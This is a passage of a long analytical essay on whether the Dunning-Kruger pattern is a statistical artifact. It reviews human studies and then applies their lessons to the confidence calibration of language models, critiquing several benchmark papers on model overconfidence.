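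So the limits can produce the right shape, but with errors of the size these students made, they don't flatten the better students' predictions enough. Something else must have contributed. Luck is an obvious candidate, because the students made their predictions before seeing the second half of the exam, and some of those with high grades had been lucky in that half. Another candidate is a confidence slope below 1. Magnus and Peresetsky fixed the slope at 1, so their fit can't show whether a lower one would have matched the data better.

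For language models, the ceiling matters mainly when researchers compare a very strong model with a weak one. A model with 97% accuracy can't overestimate itself by more than three points, regardless of how well it knows its own abilities. If a weaker model overestimates itself by 20 points, the difference between them is partly due to the stronger model having less room to overestimate itself. Models that rarely state confidence below 80% also have a floor, but it comes from their own behavior, since the scale allows them to state 30%.

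### What "artifact" means

In the class where every student had a 60% chance and said so, nobody misjudged their skill. The overestimation was an artifact that came entirely from how the researcher sorted the results. The term "artifact" fits the four models that always state 90% much less well. A user who trusts the weakest of them will expect it to be wrong one time in ten, but it will be wrong seven times in ten. That error matters to the user even though the plot of the errors follows from a mathematical identity. A confidence slope below 1 on a long test is a real failure to track performance.

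People on both sides of the dispute accept that the misjudgments are real even if the pattern is a statistical artifact. Gelman writes that even if the whole effect is regression to the mean, "it's still happening". Dunning says the misjudgments exist whatever produces them, and cites the case of more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology rotation. Those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+. The low scorers' overestimates may matter for their future patients regardless of the cause.

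But the cause is what the dual-burden account is about, and here the critics have the better of the argument. The pattern alone can't show that the unskilled have a special deficit, because it appears even when the weak and the strong are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Let $c_R$ be a model's average confidence in its right answers and $c_W$ its average confidence in its wrong ones. Its overall confidence is a weighted average of the two:

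$$C = A\,c_R + (1-A)\,c_W = c_W + (c_R - c_W)\,A$$

Suppose every model, strong or weak, states 90% confidence in its right answers ($c_R$) and 80% in its wrong ones ($c_W$). Mean confidence then rises with accuracy at a slope of $c_R - c_W$, or 0.1. Models with accuracies of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% overestimate themselves by 53, 35, 17 and −1 points. The weakest model is as good as the strongest at recognising its mistakes, but it overestimates itself more because it makes more mistakes and states 80% confidence in each. For the slope to be 1, every model would have to state 100% confidence in all its right answers and 0% in all its wrong ones. Any lower level of discrimination, if equal across models, produces a Dunning-Kruger pattern. Evidence for the dual burden would have to show that the gap between $c_R$ and $c_W$ narrows as accuracy falls.

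## Experiments on people designed to get around the artifacts

Luck is the easiest artifact to remove. Researchers need two separate tests of skill, so that lucky guesses on one can't both raise a person's rank and lower their apparent overestimation. It is harder to find out whether the unskilled lack an insight that the skilled have, or whether everyone judges their own work about equally badly. Psychologists still disagree, partly because they mean different things by "insight".

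### A second measure of skill

Krueger and Mueller, who proposed that regression plus a general bias explains the pattern, used a second test in 2002 to correct for regression and found no Dunning-Kruger effect. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, suspect that this method overcorrected. A very noisy second test ranks people almost at random, so it hides a real relationship as well as a false one. The test-retest correlation was only 0.17 on Krueger and Mueller's difficult test and 0.56 on their easy one.

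Feld and colleagues worked out how much luck distorts the usual analysis. Let $\beta$ be the slope of people's self-assessed skill on their true skill, and let $L$ be the share of the variance in test scores that comes from luck. Their result then amounts to

$$\text{slope of overestimation on score} = (\beta - 1) - \beta L$$

The first term is the real relationship and the second is the distortion. If people know their own skill exactly ($\beta = 1$) and luck makes up half the variance, the slope is −0.5 even though nobody is overconfident.

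Their remedy is an instrumental variable, a method economists use when error contaminates a measurement. It replaces the ordinary slope with

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\text{overestimation},\ \text{second measure})}{\operatorname{cov}(\text{first score},\ \text{second measure})}$$

Luck on the first test drops out of both covariances, provided it is unrelated to the second measure. The covariance in the denominator therefore reflects only skill, whereas Krueger and Mueller's regression in effect divided by the variance of the second score, which luck inflates.

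Feld and colleagues tested this on a class of 89 economics students at Maastricht University, asking them four weeks before an exam to predict their grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Seventy-five answered, and those who came within a quarter of a point could win a €20 voucher. The second measure of skill was the students' first-year grade average. After the correction, less skilled students were still more overconfident than skilled ones, but the relationship between skill and overconfidence was significantly weaker than in an ordinary regression. So luck explains only part of the pattern. The correction may even overstate the role of luck. Students know their own averages, and one whose average was lucky may expect too much of the next exam, which would push the estimated relationship toward zero.

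Dunning correctly cites this study as evidence that the effect persists without double-dipping. But the students predicted their scores before seeing the exam, so the result doesn't show whether weak students can spot their own mistakes. The same result would appear if predicted scores rose only slightly with actual scores across the whole class.

The same algebra weakens another part of Dunning's defence, his claim to Nautilus that standard corrections for regression to the mean dampen the effect "only a little". His main example is a set of studies that he, Kruger, Joyce Ehrlinger and colleagues published in 2008. According to Feld and colleagues, the 2008 team regressed overestimation on the test score and then divided the slope by the test's reliability. The reliability in the example above is one half, so this "correction" changes the slope from −0.5 to −1, and people who know their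 own skill perfectly would appear to have no idea of it. Dividing by reliability does work when the analyst regresses the raw self-estimate on the score, because luck then appears on only one side of the regression.

Some researchers who correct for luck no longer find the effect. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes a study by Chris Dawson and David de Meza in *Psychological Review*, which reanalysed large replication datasets with a method that allows for randomness in people's predictions as well as in their scores. With this method, the most able people were the most overconfident. As with McKnight's simulations, the question is whether the correction removes only careless answers from the predictions, as it should, or also removes people's real ignorance of how they did.

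### Curves and uneven scatter

A straight line with a slope below 1 describes people who all track their performance to the same limited degree. If low scorers have less insight than others, the line should bend. To see why, take the earlier formula for average confidence, $C = c_W + (c_R - c_W)A$, and suppose that the gap between confidence in right answers ($c_R$) and in wrong ones ($c_W$) grows in proportion to accuracy, so that it equals $kA$. Then

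$$C = c_W + kA^2$$

which is nearly flat among the weakest performers and steep among the strongest.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for such a bend by adding a squared term to the regression of self-rating on test score. They also ran a Glejser test, which correlates test scores with people's distances from the fitted line, whether above or below it. If low scorers' self-ratings scatter more widely around the line, the correlation should be negative. The 929 participants, from the general community, rated their own intelligence and then took the Advanced Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract pattern puzzles. The relationship was almost perfectly straight, and the Glejser correlation was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

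The main objection concerned the rating scale. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes, and Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted the boxes to IQ points in equal steps from 40 to 160. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, points out that box 20 then means an IQ of 135, which is the 99th percentile. Someone who ticks box 20 more likely means "better than about 80% of people", an IQ of about 112. Hiller thought the conversion exaggerated errors at the top and shrank them at the bottom, which could hide a real difference. The worry was reasonable, but *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) reports that the data showed no effect after Hiller's conversion either. Dunning made a similar complaint to Nautilus and added that "intelligence" means different things to different people, a problem that changing the conversion can't fix.

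Curtis Dunkel, Joseph Nedelec and Dimitri van der Linden replied in 2023 with a nationally representative American survey, and they did find a modest bend in the relationship between measured and self-rated intelligence. Their measure of self-rated intelligence was crude, with just two questions, one with six possible answers and one with four.

Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, had much better measures. They followed 4,429 people from a British study of children born in one week of 1970, and combined 18 ability tests taken at ages five, ten and sixteen. For self-ratings they combined seven questions from ages ten and sixteen, such as whether the child was good at mathematics. With both measures in standard deviations, the fitted curve was

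$$\text{self-rating} = -0.119 + 0.553\,z + 0.119\,z^2$$

where $z$ is ability. The slope is about 0.32 for a child one standard deviation below average and 0.79 for one the same distance above, so abler children's self-ratings followed their ability more than twice as closely. The bend remained after Adamecz and colleagues dropped the top and bottom tenth of the children, which matters because both tests and rating scales work badly at the extremes. (When they also split that trimmed sample by sex, the bend among boys alone was no longer clear.)

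Adding the squared term raises the share of variance explained from 25.0% to 27.6%. Adamecz and colleagues call this a 10% improvement and compare it with the 1.1% that Dunkel's team found and the 2–4% that Gignac and Zajenkowski had proposed as the smallest effect worth caring about. If those other figures are shares of total variance, as is usual, the fair comparison is 2.6 percentage points, which makes the effect real but small. The children had also had years of marks and teachers' comments, so their self-ratings may reflect how clear that feedback was about where they stood.

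Two other groups ran the quartile analysis and the newer tests on the same data. In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022) asked 281 people, mostly university students, to rate their verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence and then take a 20-item test of each. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) asked people to think of creative uses for objects such as a brick or a car tyre. Independent raters scored the ideas, and participants judged their own creativity, in general and compared with others, before and after the task.

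| Study | Participants | Skill | Quartile pattern | Bend in the line | Wider scatter among low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gignac and Zajenkowski | 929 | Abstract reasoning | Yes | No | No (−0.05) |
| Hofer and colleagues | 281 | Verbal | Yes | Uncertain | Yes (−0.17) |
| | | Numerical | No | Only with one unusual participant | No (0.04) |
| | | Spatial | Yes | No | No (0.03) |
| Lebuda and colleagues | 425 and 317 | Creative ideas | Yes | Not consistently | Not consistently |
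| Adamecz and colleagues | 4,429 | School-age abilities | Yes | Yes | Not part of their main analysis |

The creativity studies show how easily a quartile chart can produce a Dunning-Kruger effect. On most of the measures, participants slightly underrated themselves on average, and their self-ratings correlated only weakly with the raters' scores (0.14 to 0.32), but the chart showed the effect every time.

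The tests that replaced it have weaknesses too. Lebuda and colleagues note that a negative Glejser correlation shows that low scorers misjudge themselves by more than high scorers do, but not whether they overestimate or underestimate themselves. Hofer and colleagues found no bend among 281 mostly well-educated people, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the sample included few of the low scorers the theory is about.

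### Confidence in single answers

In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) asked people about individual answers, which none of these other studies did. Theirs is the most thorough attempt so far to test the dual burden itself. They registered the design and analysis in advance. The 151 participants, all students or graduates, each attempted 48 pattern puzzles used only to measure skill. They then attempted 90 more, each with two possible solutions, rating their confidence after each one from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they estimated their rank among 100 students and their score on a scale where 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect.

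Because skill was measured on the first set of puzzles and the errors on the second, luck could not create a correlation between them. The Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared, with skill correlating at −0.57 with the error in people's estimated rank and at −0.43 with the error in their estimated score.

To measure insight, McIntosh and colleagues borrowed from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how well people tell two kinds of stimulus apart. The basic quantity is

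$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations. Someone who picks the first solution in 84% of the puzzles where it is correct, and in 16% of those where it is wrong, has a $d'$ of about 2. A guesser has 0. The confidence ratings then yield a second number, meta-$d'$. It is the $d'$ that a person with perfect insight would need in order to produce the observed ratings. If meta-$d'$ equals $d'$, the person's confidence makes use of everything that went into the answers. If it is half as large, some of that information got lost on the way.

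| Measure | What it describes | Correlation with $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-$d'$ | How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.66 |
| Meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$ | How much of the available information confidence uses | −0.13 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Confidence averaged equally over right and wrong answers | General tendency to feel sure | 0.30 |

Weak performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The gap between $c_R$ and $c_W$ was narrower for them, as the dual-burden account requires, because everyone was about equally unsure when wrong but strong performers were much surer than weak ones when right. The middle row shows that weak performers used the information they had as fully as strong performers did. But they had less of it, because someone who can't see the rule in a puzzle has little basis for judging the answer.

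The poorest performers, who did little better than guess, were not very confident either. Their average rating was about 2.3, roughly what the best performers gave when they got a puzzle wrong. McIntosh and colleagues interpret this as appropriate humility, but a critic could reply that someone who is guessing should give a rating of 1. The ratings can't settle this disagreement because they aren't probabilities. A stated confidence of 50% on a two-option question would clearly have meant a guess.

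Dunning seems to have meant this study when he told Nautilus about one that gave "beautiful support" to the 1999 theory, although the researchers thought otherwise. He said they had statistically separated the ability to judge a performance from the ability to produce one, and then found that the best performers judged no better than the worst. Before the separation, the best performers did judge better, and in real life the two abilities are not separated. Dunning has a good case here, because the 1999 paper argued that people use the same knowledge to do a task and to judge it, and the first row of the table fits that well.

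The other half of Dunning's theory is that poor insight *causes* the overestimation. The evidence is against this, though less decisively than McIntosh and colleagues say. They used path analysis, which divides a correlation among the routes that could produce it. Negative values strengthen the Dunning-Kruger pattern. For estimated rank, the route from skill through test performance had a strength of −0.68, while the routes through metacognition summed to 0.14. For estimated scores, the figures were −0.45 and 0.15. Differences in insight therefore slightly weakened the pattern. An earlier study by the same group, which tested pointing at dots and remembering their positions, also found that performance produced the pattern and insight contributed little.

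There are two reasons for caution. First, the error is the self-estimate minus performance, so a strong path through performance is nearly guaranteed whenever estimates rise more slowly than scores. Second, poor insight should raise weak performers' estimates toward some default and lower strong performers' estimates toward it. The path model is additive, so it averages these opposite effects and may show almost no effect of insight.

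McIntosh and colleagues also compared models by AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, and a model with no metacognitive routes did far better than the others. This is weak evidence, because AIC values are comparable only between models of the same variables. Dropping a route with a strength of zero should have changed the AIC by about two points but lowered it by more than 1,200, so the simpler models evidently left out whole variables.

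*A rational model of the Dunning-Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers* (2021), by Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths, treats a self-estimate as an inference. A person starts with an expectation of how they will do, forms a rough impression of whether each answer was right, and combines the two. Rough impressions can produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern even if everyone reasons well, so Jansen's team tested whether the impressions are equally accurate for everyone. They ran two studies, each with more than 3,500 people, who took a quiz in logic or grammar and estimated how they had done. Dunning reports that the errors in these estimates were best predicted by a model in which poor performers were worse at judging whether their answers were right. According to Hofer and colleagues, Jansen's team warned against assuming the same in other fields.

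Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, analysed two samples that match Jansen's in size and subject, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Gignac compared a straight line with a flexible curve and measured how far the curve rose above the line among low scorers. The extra overestimation peaked at 7 to 9 percentile points and affected about 0.2% of participants, roughly seven people in each sample, all of whom scored no better than chance. Test scores that low were unreliable.

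These results can both be true. Jansen's model describes how well people judge their own answers, and Gignac's curve measures how much more the weakest performers overestimate themselves than a shared straight line predicts. Poor performers can be less sensitive to evidence, as McIntosh's puzzle results also suggest, while the slope of the shared line still accounts for most of their overestimation.

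### Difficulty and false beliefs

If a shared slope and a shared bias produce the pattern, changing the bias should change who looks unaware. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman tested this in *Skilled or unskilled, but still unaware of it* (2006) by varying how hard the tasks were. People tend to rank themselves low on a hard task because they notice their own trouble and forget that everyone else is struggling too. The best and worst performers misjudged their rank by about the same amount on moderately difficult tasks, but the best were less accurate than the worst on harder ones.

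In Krueger and Mueller's equation, the upward bias that fitted the 1999 logic test makes weak students misjudge their rank by far more than strong ones. If the bias is equally large but downward, a student at the 12th percentile overestimates their rank by only 19 points, while one at the 86th underestimates it by 48, even though no student's insight has changed.

McIntosh and colleagues found opposite patterns when the same people estimated their rank and their score. Participants placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, and weak performers made the larger errors. Strong performers made larger errors than weak ones when estimating scores, where the average guess was 62 and the real average was 78.

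Difficulty has the reverse effect on people's estimates of their own scores, which they overestimate more on hard tasks (the hard-easy effect). Dunning told Nautilus that people choose the best answer they can find, so they feel at least moderately confident whether or not they can do the task. That explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require the skilled and the unskilled to differ in insight. Language models are usually asked how likely their own answers are to be right, so the hard-easy effect is what matters for them, and Burson's reversal doesn't carry over.

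More broadly, Dunning complains that critics treat one chart from 1999 as if it were the whole field. He cites a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 of whom failed the assessment. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed before watching themselves on video, and only 17 did afterwards. This comparison doesn't use percentiles or quartiles, but it has a familiar problem. If every student had simply assumed a pass, the 59 who passed would have been right and the 36 who failed wrong, even with no difference in insight between them. The video result is more informative because 19 students still didn't recognise their own failure after watching it. Showing a special deficit would also require knowing how well the passing students judged the same videos.

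Dunning's strongest argument concerns false beliefs. In his study with Elanor Williams and Kruger, participants answered financial questions and gave the chance that each answer was right. One question was what £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265, but people who think money grows in a straight line confidently answer £200. People with no theory know that they are guessing. The Dunning-Kruger effect was strongest among those who applied a wrong rule consistently, a difference that noise in a test score wouldn't produce. McIntosh and colleagues also accept that people who follow a mistaken rule can be confidently wrong, but they regard such cases as special, while Dunning regards them as central. How common these cases are probably varies by subject, but nobody has measured this across subjects.

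Describing his recent work, Dunning told Nautilus that experts are better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but are more confident than novices when they are wrong. A single average of overconfidence would not separate these two effects.

### Six checks for a study of models

Most of what psychologists learned from this dispute applies to any test-taker that can state a confidence, including a language model.

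1. Analyse the stated confidence itself, and not only the difference between confidence and accuracy. A plot of one against the other shows the confidence slope directly.

2. Estimate skill on separate items. Researchers can rank models, or subjects, on one half of the questions and compute overestimation on the other half. This matters mainly when researchers cut a benchmark into small subjects. When the halves are small, the instrumental-variable formula keeps noise in the ranking from hiding a real effect.

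3. Test for curvature and unequal spread. A straight line with even scatter means that weak and strong performers share one shallow slope. A bend, or wider scatter at the low end, is a reason to look for something particular to the weak, though the bounds of the scale can cause either.

4. Model the bounds. A tobit model like Magnus and Peresetsky's can allow for the limits at 0% and 100%, as long as the errors it assumes are no larger than the real ones. Repeating the analysis without the cases near the limits, as Adamecz and colleagues did, is a simpler safeguard.

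5. Measure discrimination apart from average confidence. AUROC does this, as does the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers. McIntosh's results add a warning. A weak model may discriminate poorly only because it knows too little about the questions, which is different from making poor use of what it knows.

6. Have enough independent participants. Gignac and Zajenkowski put the minimum for the tests of curvature and spread at 200 people, as Lebuda and colleagues report. With 11 participants, even an ordinary correlation has to exceed 0.60 to reach the usual 5% level of significance, and with six it has to exceed 0.81.

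Research on models has the most trouble passing the last check, and testing more models doesn't necessarily help. Unlike students in a class, who grew up in different homes and learned from different teachers, language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of web pages and books. Models from one company often share much of their training data and the later training that teaches them how to answer, including how sure to sound. Some developers also train small models on the output of larger ones, which can pass on habits of expression along with knowledge.

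Statisticians have a standard formula for samples that come in families. If $n$ models fall into families of $m$ members each, and the correlation within a family is $\rho$, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Twelve models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, are worth about three and a half. The formula also assumes that the families are unrelated to each other, which overlapping training data makes doubtful.

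Shared lineage can create a false pattern as well as make a real one look more certain than it is. Suppose one company's models always state 95% confidence, another's always state 75%, and the first company's models happen to be weaker. The weaker models will overestimate themselves more because the two companies' models state confidence differently. Asking each model ten thousand more questions would measure its accuracy more precisely, but the comparison would still include only two companies.

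## Comparisons between models: do weaker ones overestimate themselves more?

In most published comparisons, weaker language models overestimate themselves more than stronger ones, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. Any slope of confidence against accuracy below 1 produces that pattern, so the slope is more informative. If it is near zero, strong and weak models express about the same confidence and differ only in how often they are right. If it is negative, weaker models are more confident in absolute terms, which would be a stronger effect than Kruger and Dunning found in students, and one that subtracting accuracy from confidence can't create.

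Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023) began research on this question with *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*. They gave nine chatbots 40 questions on common misconceptions, mathematics and law-school logic, and asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 10 before and after each answer. GPT-4 got the most questions right (25) and was also the most confident, with an average rating of 8.9 before answering. It rated itself above 7 on all 40 questions, including the 15 it got wrong. Singh and colleagues saw parallels with the Dunning-Kruger effect but concluded that they had no solid evidence for it, a more cautious conclusion than those in later papers.

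### Four models and 24,000 answers

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, tested only four models but drew a much firmer conclusion, calling their results "compelling evidence" of a Dunning-Kruger-like pattern. Each model answered 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for 24,000 answers in all, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage) and TriviaQA (general knowledge without answer options). Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 answered 23.3% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 95.7%.

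| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overestimation (points) | Reported standard deviation of confidence | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 99.5 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4 | 86.0 | 10.6 | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9 | 97.9 | 27.0 | 6.8 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3 | 95.7 | 72.4 | 9.4 | 20.3 |

In this table, the correlation between overestimation and accuracy is −0.98, but the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy is only −0.08. For each one-point rise in accuracy, confidence falls by 0.02 points, so overestimation falls by 1.02 points. This is almost the same as the 1-point fall that four models with identical confidence would have shown.

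Kimi K2 accounts for nearly all of this pattern. Its accuracy was 48 points below the next model's, while the other three were within ten points of each other. Among those three, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least overconfident but ranked second in accuracy. Ghosh and Panday write that better models showed "progressively better calibration", but the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a worse ECE than Haiku (0.185 against 0.122).

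The 24,000 answers are enough to estimate each model's accuracy to within about a percentage point, but the comparison between models still rests on only four of them. The paper tests only whether the models differ in accuracy. Those tests show that Kimi K2 scored worse than the others, but they don't show whether models that score worse overestimate themselves more.

Kimi K2's score is doubtful. HellaSwag has four options per question, so a model that guessed every time would get about 25% right, and over 1,500 questions it would almost never stray more than three or four points from that. Kimi K2 got 6.6%, which is too far below chance for weakness to explain. On TriviaQA it got 3.9%, while the other three models got between 46% and 60%. Many of its correct answers probably never reached the grader, though this is only an inference. The scoring program may have failed to find Kimi K2's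 answer in its reply, or the model may have used up its allowance of 8,192 tokens for reasoning before it answered properly. Ghosh and Panday instead attribute the overconfidence to training that rewards confident replies.

A fault of this kind produces the pattern directly. If grading errors shift a model's measured accuracy by $e$, its measured overestimation becomes

$$C - (A + e) = (C - A) - e$$

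Wrongly marking half of a model's answers as errors therefore lowers its measured accuracy and raises its measured overestimation by 50 points each. This is the double-dipping problem again, except that errors from a broken grader, unlike luck, don't average out over 1,500 questions. If Kimi K2 had scored 75% with the same stated confidence, it would have overestimated itself by 21 points, less than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

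The paper also reports standard deviations for Haiku's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence that are too large for ratings between 0 and 100. Ratings on that scale with mean $m$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$, reached when every rating is either 0 or 100. Haiku's mean of 86 gives a limit of 34.7, but the paper reports 41.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's standard deviation of 16.1 is more than twice its limit. Unless the standard deviations are miscalculated, some of the recorded confidences must lie outside the scale, perhaps because the program took another number in the reply for the rating. A few extreme values would also explain why the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence and its correctness was only 0.011 when calculated from the raw numbers, but 0.090 from ranks.

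Haiku's large standard deviation is impossible, so it can't support Ghosh and Panday's interpretation that the model adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question. Haiku may well do that, though, since its average confidence ranged from 74% on HellaSwag to 94% on ARC, far more than the Gemini models' did.

### Clinical questions: a slope below zero

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that weaker models are more confident in absolute terms. The researchers took 655 questions from medical licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each twice, for a total of 1,965 questions. Twelve models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose an answer to each question and divided 100 points of confidence among the four options.

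Omar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.40 between models' accuracy and their average confidence in their correct answers. Using confidence in all answers instead, the published averages for the 12 models give a correlation of −0.46 and a confidence slope of −0.47, so a model that was ten points more accurate was typically about five points less confident. Overestimation therefore fell by nearly 1.5 points for each additional point of accuracy. It would have fallen by one point if every model had stated the same confidence.

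Neither of the main statistical objections explains this result. The correlation doesn't use a difference between scores, and random error in measured accuracy pulls a slope toward zero but can't make it negative.

Omar and colleagues report P = .001, but a correlation of −0.40 among 12 models has a P value of about 0.2. A correlation of that size needs about 60 data points to reach P = .001. The paper probably used 60 pairs, one for each of the 12 models in each of five specialties, since its methods section describes correlating the averages "across models and medical fields". These pairs aren't independent, because a model that sounds sure about surgery will usually sound sure about paediatrics too. If the five results from each model have a correlation of 0.8, the standard correction for clustered samples reduces the 60 pairs to an effective sample of about 14. The negative slope is therefore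 suggestive, but a different set of 12 models could easily have shown none.

Comparing models from the same developer gives a better idea of what lies behind it.

| Developer | Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overestimation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | 80.0 | 31.6 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 57.3 | −6.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 75.5 | 29.5 |
| | Qwen2-72B | 57.8 | 57.7 | −0.1 |
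| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 33.3 |
| | GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.1 | 18.1 |
| | GPT-4o | 73.8 | 63.0 | −10.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 71.7 | 68.5 | −3.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 69.7 | −4.3 |

The large Llama model was 23 points less confident than the small one, and the large Qwen model was 18 points less confident than its small counterpart. Differences between companies can't explain these gaps, so the two pairs are better evidence for a real effect than the correlation across all 12 models. The pattern is less consistent among OpenAI's models. Accuracy rose by 17 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 while confidence hardly changed, but from GPT-4 to GPT-4o accuracy rose by only eight points and confidence dropped by 21.

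These models may differ in more than skill. Omar and colleagues also tested Llama-OpenBio-70B, a medical version of Llama-3-70B. It was four points less accurate than Llama-3-70B but 21 points more confident. The small drop in accuracy probably didn't cause such a large rise in confidence, and the extra training is a more likely explanation.

Omar and colleagues asked models to divide 100 points among the answer options, which may also have contributed to the negative slope. Xiong and colleagues found that models of that generation usually stated 80% or more when asked for a single number, yet the large Llama and Qwen models averaged under 60% in Omar and colleagues' study. A model that follows the instruction closely will give a few points to each wrong option, which lowers its confidence in the answer it chose. A weaker model may follow it less closely and put its usual 80 or 90 points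 on one option. If so, the negative slope would partly reflect how well each model follows instructions. Asking the same 12 models for a single number would show whether the slope is still negative, but nobody seems to have done this.

The paper's table also reports confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and the dual-burden account is about the difference between the two. On average, the six most accurate models were 2.8 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, compared with 0.4 points for the six least accurate. Qwen2-7B was two points more confident when it was wrong. The dual-burden account requires a smaller difference in weaker models, as found here, but the differences are far too small to account for the overestimation. None is larger than six points, while the models' average confidence ranges from 57% to 87%. The overconfident models differ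 from the others in how sure they sound in general, whether they are right or wrong.

### Small models that all sound sure

If all models are highly confident to the same degree, the more accurate ones will automatically be better calibrated. The clearest demonstration is in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026). Shen tested 11 models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Each model answered 1,271 science questions from the harder part of ARC and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong options are common misconceptions, and stated its confidence as a whole number up to 100.

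Before running the models, Shen found a serious fault in the TruthfulQA data. The correct option came first in all 817 questions in the version Shen used, including the 200 set aside for calibration, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. Small models often favour one position in a list, and a weak model that favoured "A" would have looked both accurate and well calibrated. After Shen shuffled the options, always answering "A" scored 24.8%. The original ordering would have hidden overestimation in weak models, whereas the fault suspected in Kimi K2's results, a grader that misses correct answers, would create it.

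Accuracy rose with size in every family, and ECE fell almost in step. On the science questions, the smallest Qwen model got 33.7% right with an ECE of 0.497, and the largest got 91.8% right with an ECE of 0.023. But median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, so the fall in ECE does not by itself show that larger models are better at assessing themselves. Shen explains that "accuracy climbs toward a fixed confidence level", and that the larger models do not hedge more than the small ones.

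If every model had stated 90% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be the difference between 90% and its accuracy. Across the 22 published combinations of model and test, this estimate is off by 4.4 points on average and 11 at most, while the actual ECE ranges from 2 to 69 points. On both tests, ECE falls by about 0.85 points for each additional point of accuracy. Most of these models are so overconfident that their ECE nearly equals their overestimation, so their stated confidence must rise by roughly 0.15 points for each additional point of accuracy.

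Shen also tried to correct the confidences afterwards, and the results help to show what kind of error this is. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every confidence by a constant $T$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. A large $T$ pulls every confidence toward 50% but can never take it past that point. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, no value of $T$ can calibrate it, and an error of at least 50% minus its accuracy will remain. The smallest Qwen model got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276. With the best temperature it was 0.283.

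A second method, Platt scaling, also adds a constant $b$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

This lets the whole scale move down. Shen used 200 separate questions to fit $a$ and $b$ for each pairing of model and test. The smallest Gemma model got 25.5% of the science questions right and overestimated its accuracy by 69 points. Temperature scaling cut its ECE on those questions from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.030, removing nearly all of the overestimation.

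The model's AUROC was 0.516, barely better than chance, and the correction left it unchanged. The correction lowered the model's estimate of how many of its answers were right from nearly all to about a quarter, but did not improve its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Shen's AUROC values give some sign that weaker models are also worse at spotting their mistakes.

| Family and size | Accuracy, science (%) | AUROC, science | Accuracy, TruthfulQA (%) | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
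|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 33.7 | 0.522 | 22.4 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 75.0 | 0.554 | 59.0 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.8 | 0.655 | 78.5 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.4 | 0.531 | 24.8 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.8 | 0.538 | 50.7 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 25.5 | 0.516 | 23.7 | 0.489 |
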